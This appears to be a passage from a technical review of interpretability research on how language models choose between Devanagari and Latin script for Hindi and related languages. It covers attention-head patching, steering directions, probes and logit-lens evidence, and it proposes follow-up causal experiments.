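| Intervention | Romanized prompt: answers that switch to Devanagari | Devanagari prompt: answers that switch to Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the five heads at the first token | 36% | 4% |
| Patch the five heads at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Patch five random or five lowest-ranked heads | 0% | 0% |
| Set the top ten heads to zero at every token | 0% | 20% |

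This is strong evidence that the five heads are sufficient to switch romanized Hindi to Devanagari. Patching only the top two or three, or any pair among the five, almost never caused the switch, so it seems to require several of these signals together.

The evidence that these heads are necessary is much weaker. With ten heads set to zero, the model still answered 56 of the 70 Devanagari prompts in Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that other pathways compensate. A better test would set each head to its average over both scripts instead of zero, then search for backup heads.

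The researchers conclude that Devanagari depends on a compact "gate" and that Latin letters are the model's default. They found a similar imbalance in most of the other models they tested, Llama-3.1-70B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, though different heads were involved. The effects were sometimes weaker in larger models, perhaps because more than ten heads contribute.

#### What the script margin leaves out

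The margin's formula doesn't specify how to count tokens that contain only some of a Devanagari character's bytes, such as E0 A4, which begins a Devanagari letter. In a hypothetical case where complete Devanagari tokens have a total probability of 0.2, this fragment has 0.4 and Latin tokens have 0.4, the margin is log(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, if the fragment is excluded and log(0.6/0.4), or +0.41, if it is counted as Devanagari. Excluding it therefore makes the model appear to prefer Latin letters. A head that promoted Devanagari entirely through this fragment would also have no effect on a margin that excludes it.

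A token containing only the byte E0 is even harder to classify, because E0 also begins Bengali, Tamil and Thai characters. Judging by the Nepali token counts, the problem is probably small in Llama-3 and larger in Qwen3. The researcher could assign E0 A4 and E0 A5 to Devanagari, leave out tokens that are only E0, and check whether the ranking of the heads changes. The generation test avoids the issue because it classifies finished text.

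Neither test separates English from romanized Hindi. *V*<sub>lat</sub> contains words from both, so a head that makes the model answer in English would lower the margin just as a head for Latin script would. A check of the script alone also counts an English answer to a Devanagari prompt as a success. The 77 percent figure may therefore include changes of language, and it would be useful to count English and romanized Hindi answers separately.

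#### Urdu, Marathi and other languages

To test whether the heads were specific to Hindi, Gurgurov and colleagues repeated the search on Arabic and found largely the same top heads. They then patched the heads from the Hindi and Arabic searches on ten questions each in Urdu, Marathi, Russian, Greek and Japanese. Patching at every token changed the script in most of these languages, more reliably to the native script than to Latin letters.

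Each run received patched activations from prompts in its own language, so Urdu runs received Urdu activations, for example. The result shows that the same heads handle script in several languages, but not that they write the same signal in each. To test whether they do, a researcher would have to insert an activation from a Hindi prompt into an Urdu run.

One Marathi example suggests that the heads carry more than script. The prompt मला एक छोटी गोष्ट सांगा ("tell me a short story") normally produced a Marathi story in Devanagari. When the researchers patched in activations from the romanized prompt, the story began *Ek baar ek chhote sa gav mein*, which is Hindi in Latin letters. The unpatched model also answered the romanized Marathi prompt in romanized Hindi, and patching in the opposite direction changed that answer to Marathi in Devanagari. The language changed along with the script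 in both cases, but a test based only on the letters would count both as successful script changes.

This result comes from a single prompt with ten patched heads, which is too little evidence for a finding about the heads, but it is a reason to run the test on many Marathi sentences. The design also calls for this comparison because Hindi and Marathi share the Devanagari script.

### A direction for Latin script

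Gurgurov and colleagues also changed the script without selecting any heads. At each layer, they took the difference between the average residual stream for romanized and native sentences and scaled it to length 1:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{lat}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{nat}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{lat}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{nat}} \rVert}$$

*Tracing Language Model Decisions to Neurons and Attention Heads in Hindi* used 900 pairs of sentences. Adding 0.25 times this vector at every layer usually moved the answer towards Latin letters, and subtracting it moved the answer towards the native script. Switches to the native script needed a smaller multiple of the vector and succeeded more often. In one example, the model gave a sensible answer in romanized Hindi to a Devanagari question about managing time.

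A direction averaged over Hindi and Arabic also turned answers in Greek, Chinese and most other non-Latin scripts into Latin letters. Subtracting it had less consistent effects, shifting some Polish answers into Cyrillic, some French ones into Arabic and some Indonesian ones into Thai. The direction therefore seems to distinguish Latin from non-Latin script, but not one non-Latin script from another. The choice of Devanagari for Hindi must depend on other information, perhaps the language itself.

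Probes gave similar results about where this happens. A classifier could barely separate the two scripts in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B but separated them almost perfectly in the late ones. The low early scores are surprising because the letters of the prompt differ from the start, but they do not mean that the model has lost track of the script. The probe averaged over all tokens in a sentence, and in early layers that average may reflect mostly individual words.

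### Romanized words in the middle layers

When a model writes Hindi in Devanagari, its middle and late layers sometimes seem to represent the word in Latin letters first. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanization. In one example, Llama-2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi as दरवाज़ा. The logit lens, which reads a next-token prediction from a middle layer, showed pieces of *darwaza* in layers 20 to 29 before the Devanagari appeared.

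The researchers tested the last ten layers of several models, counting a romanized token as present at a layer if the lens gave it a probability above 0.1. Hindi and five of the six other languages showed latent romanization; Chinese did not. In Gemma-2 9B, romanized tokens appeared in at most about 1 percent of cases at the first token of a word and in as much as 20 percent at the last. *The Latin Substrate* reports higher rates when the model converts a word from one script into another, such as Malayalam into Devanagari.

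These figures do not show that the model needs the romanized form. The lens finds the vocabulary tokens closest to a vector. If the vector represents the sound *da*, both "da" and द may be close to it even if the model does not romanize the word first. For tokens inside a word, Saji and colleagues count any substring of the word's romanization as a match, and short strings such as "a" or "ar" are also common in English words. In models that split Devanagari characters into bytes, the lens output is hard to read.

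The timing also limits what latent romanization can explain, because romanized tokens are rarest at the first token of the answer, where the model has to choose a script.

An intervention could test whether the model uses the romanized form. While the model writes दरवाज़ा, the researcher would remove the direction of the token "dar" from the middle layers and measure how much the probability of the Devanagari word drops. As a control, the researcher would remove the directions of unrelated Latin tokens that are equally probable. Repeating the test with a translation prompt whose answer is a synonym with a different sound would check that the intervention affects the spelling and not the meaning.

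The causal evidence in *RomanLens* concerns meaning. The researchers gave Gemma-2 9B a prompt to translate a word such as "elephant" from Hindi into Italian, and copied the residual stream at that word into a prompt to translate a different word from Malayalam. The model then tended to produce the Italian for "elephant", whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. The two scripts gave almost the same probabilities, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far they differ) below 0.01.

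### Whether the findings conflict

Verma and colleagues describe separate subspaces for each script, while Saji and colleagues find the same concept in both. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | the most language-selective neurons | mostly different in the two scripts |
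| Karne | all active features, in Serbian | more than half shared |
| Saji and colleagues | the meaning of single words | nearly the same effect from either script |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | heads that change the script of the answer | a few late heads shared by several languages |

A model could represent the meaning of पानी and *pani* with the same features, use different neurons to recognize and spell the two forms, and rely on a few late heads to choose between them. We would expect all four results from such a model. Verma and colleagues' own data also fit this account, because the overlap between native and romanized neurons in Llama-3.2-1B was highest in the middle layers, at about 0.3.

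The two studies still conflict on romanized input. Saji and colleagues conclude that models understand it about as well as native text, but in the other study Gemma-2-9B's translations scored 0.76 from Devanagari and 0.53 from Latin letters. Saji and colleagues tested common single words, romanized by a system trained on how people write Indian languages, in prompts with five examples. The other study tested full news-style sentences in ICU's spelling. Understanding familiar words is easier, so the single-word result should not be extended to whole sentences.

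The claim that Latin script is the default needs a different kind of check. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found evidence of an English default. They took texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one. In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched many answers to English, whether the activation came from the same text or an unrelated one. The same text helped more than an unrelated one only from layer 17 onward, which indicates that the activation carried the text's content by then. The choice among languages other than English came at layer 24. These steps occurred in the same order in two other models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

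If English is the default, the many weak contributions to "Latin" output in *The Latin Substrate* may be contributions to English. Testing Hindi written in Latin letters and English written in Devanagari, as in द गर्ल इज़ हियर ("the girl is here"), would separate script from language. If Latin script is the default, the model should favour romanized Hindi over Devanagari even when English is not an option.

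### Tracing the signal back from the heads

The model may decide on a script before the five heads, which are all in layer 20 or later. The letters of the prompt differ from the first layer on, so these heads may only pass on a signal that earlier heads and neurons have prepared. Gurgurov and colleagues leave open whether feed-forward neurons compute this signal.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study of images, offers a method for tracing such a signal. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, for the letter inside a star. At the word "star", some heads located the right part of the image, and 16 later heads carried its location to the position where the answer begins. The researchers showed this by changing what the later heads read from one earlier token at a time. Changing what those heads read from "star"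 alone redirected the answer in 47 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the question mark after it. The researchers then changed the location signal at "star" but let the later heads read the original values. The original answer returned in 99.8 percent of cases, so almost all of the signal passed through those heads.

The same steps would work for script in Llama-3.1-8B, with pairs of Devanagari and romanized prompts:

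1. **Find when the signal arrives.** Copy the residual stream at the last prompt token from the Devanagari run into the romanized run, one layer at a time, and record the script margin. As in Qian and Scherrer's study, use activations from the same sentence, from an unrelated sentence and from an average over many sentences. A signal for script alone should work about equally well from all three.
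2. **Find where the heads read it.** Change what each of the five heads reads from one earlier token at a time. L30H20 and L30H23 belong to a group with shared values, so the researcher has to recalculate the output of each head separately.
3. **Find what wrote it.** At the tokens that matter, patch the outputs of earlier heads and neurons. The neurons that LAPE selects only for Devanagari are natural candidates.
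4. **Close the path.** Keep the earlier patch in place, but let the five heads read their original values. If they relay the signal, the margin should return to its romanized value.

The first step tests whether the signal is at the last token before any of the five heads acts. If copying the residual stream at layer 15 changes the margin as much as patching the heads does, the signal is already there, and the heads strengthen it or turn it into a choice of tokens. If the effect appears only between layers 20 and 30, the heads probably bring the signal from earlier words.

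The fourth step could fail even if the heads are relays. Setting ten heads to zero left most Devanagari answers unchanged, so another path may carry the same signal. In that case the margin would return only part of the way, and the remainder would measure how much of the signal bypasses the five heads.

Marathi prompts could then test whether the signal contains only script or language as well. The researcher would patch the five heads in a romanized Hindi run with activations from Devanagari Marathi, then repeat this with activations from an unrelated sentence in Devanagari Hindi. If both patches produce Hindi in Devanagari, the heads carry script. If the Marathi activations produce Marathi, the heads also carry language, and "script heads" is the wrong name.
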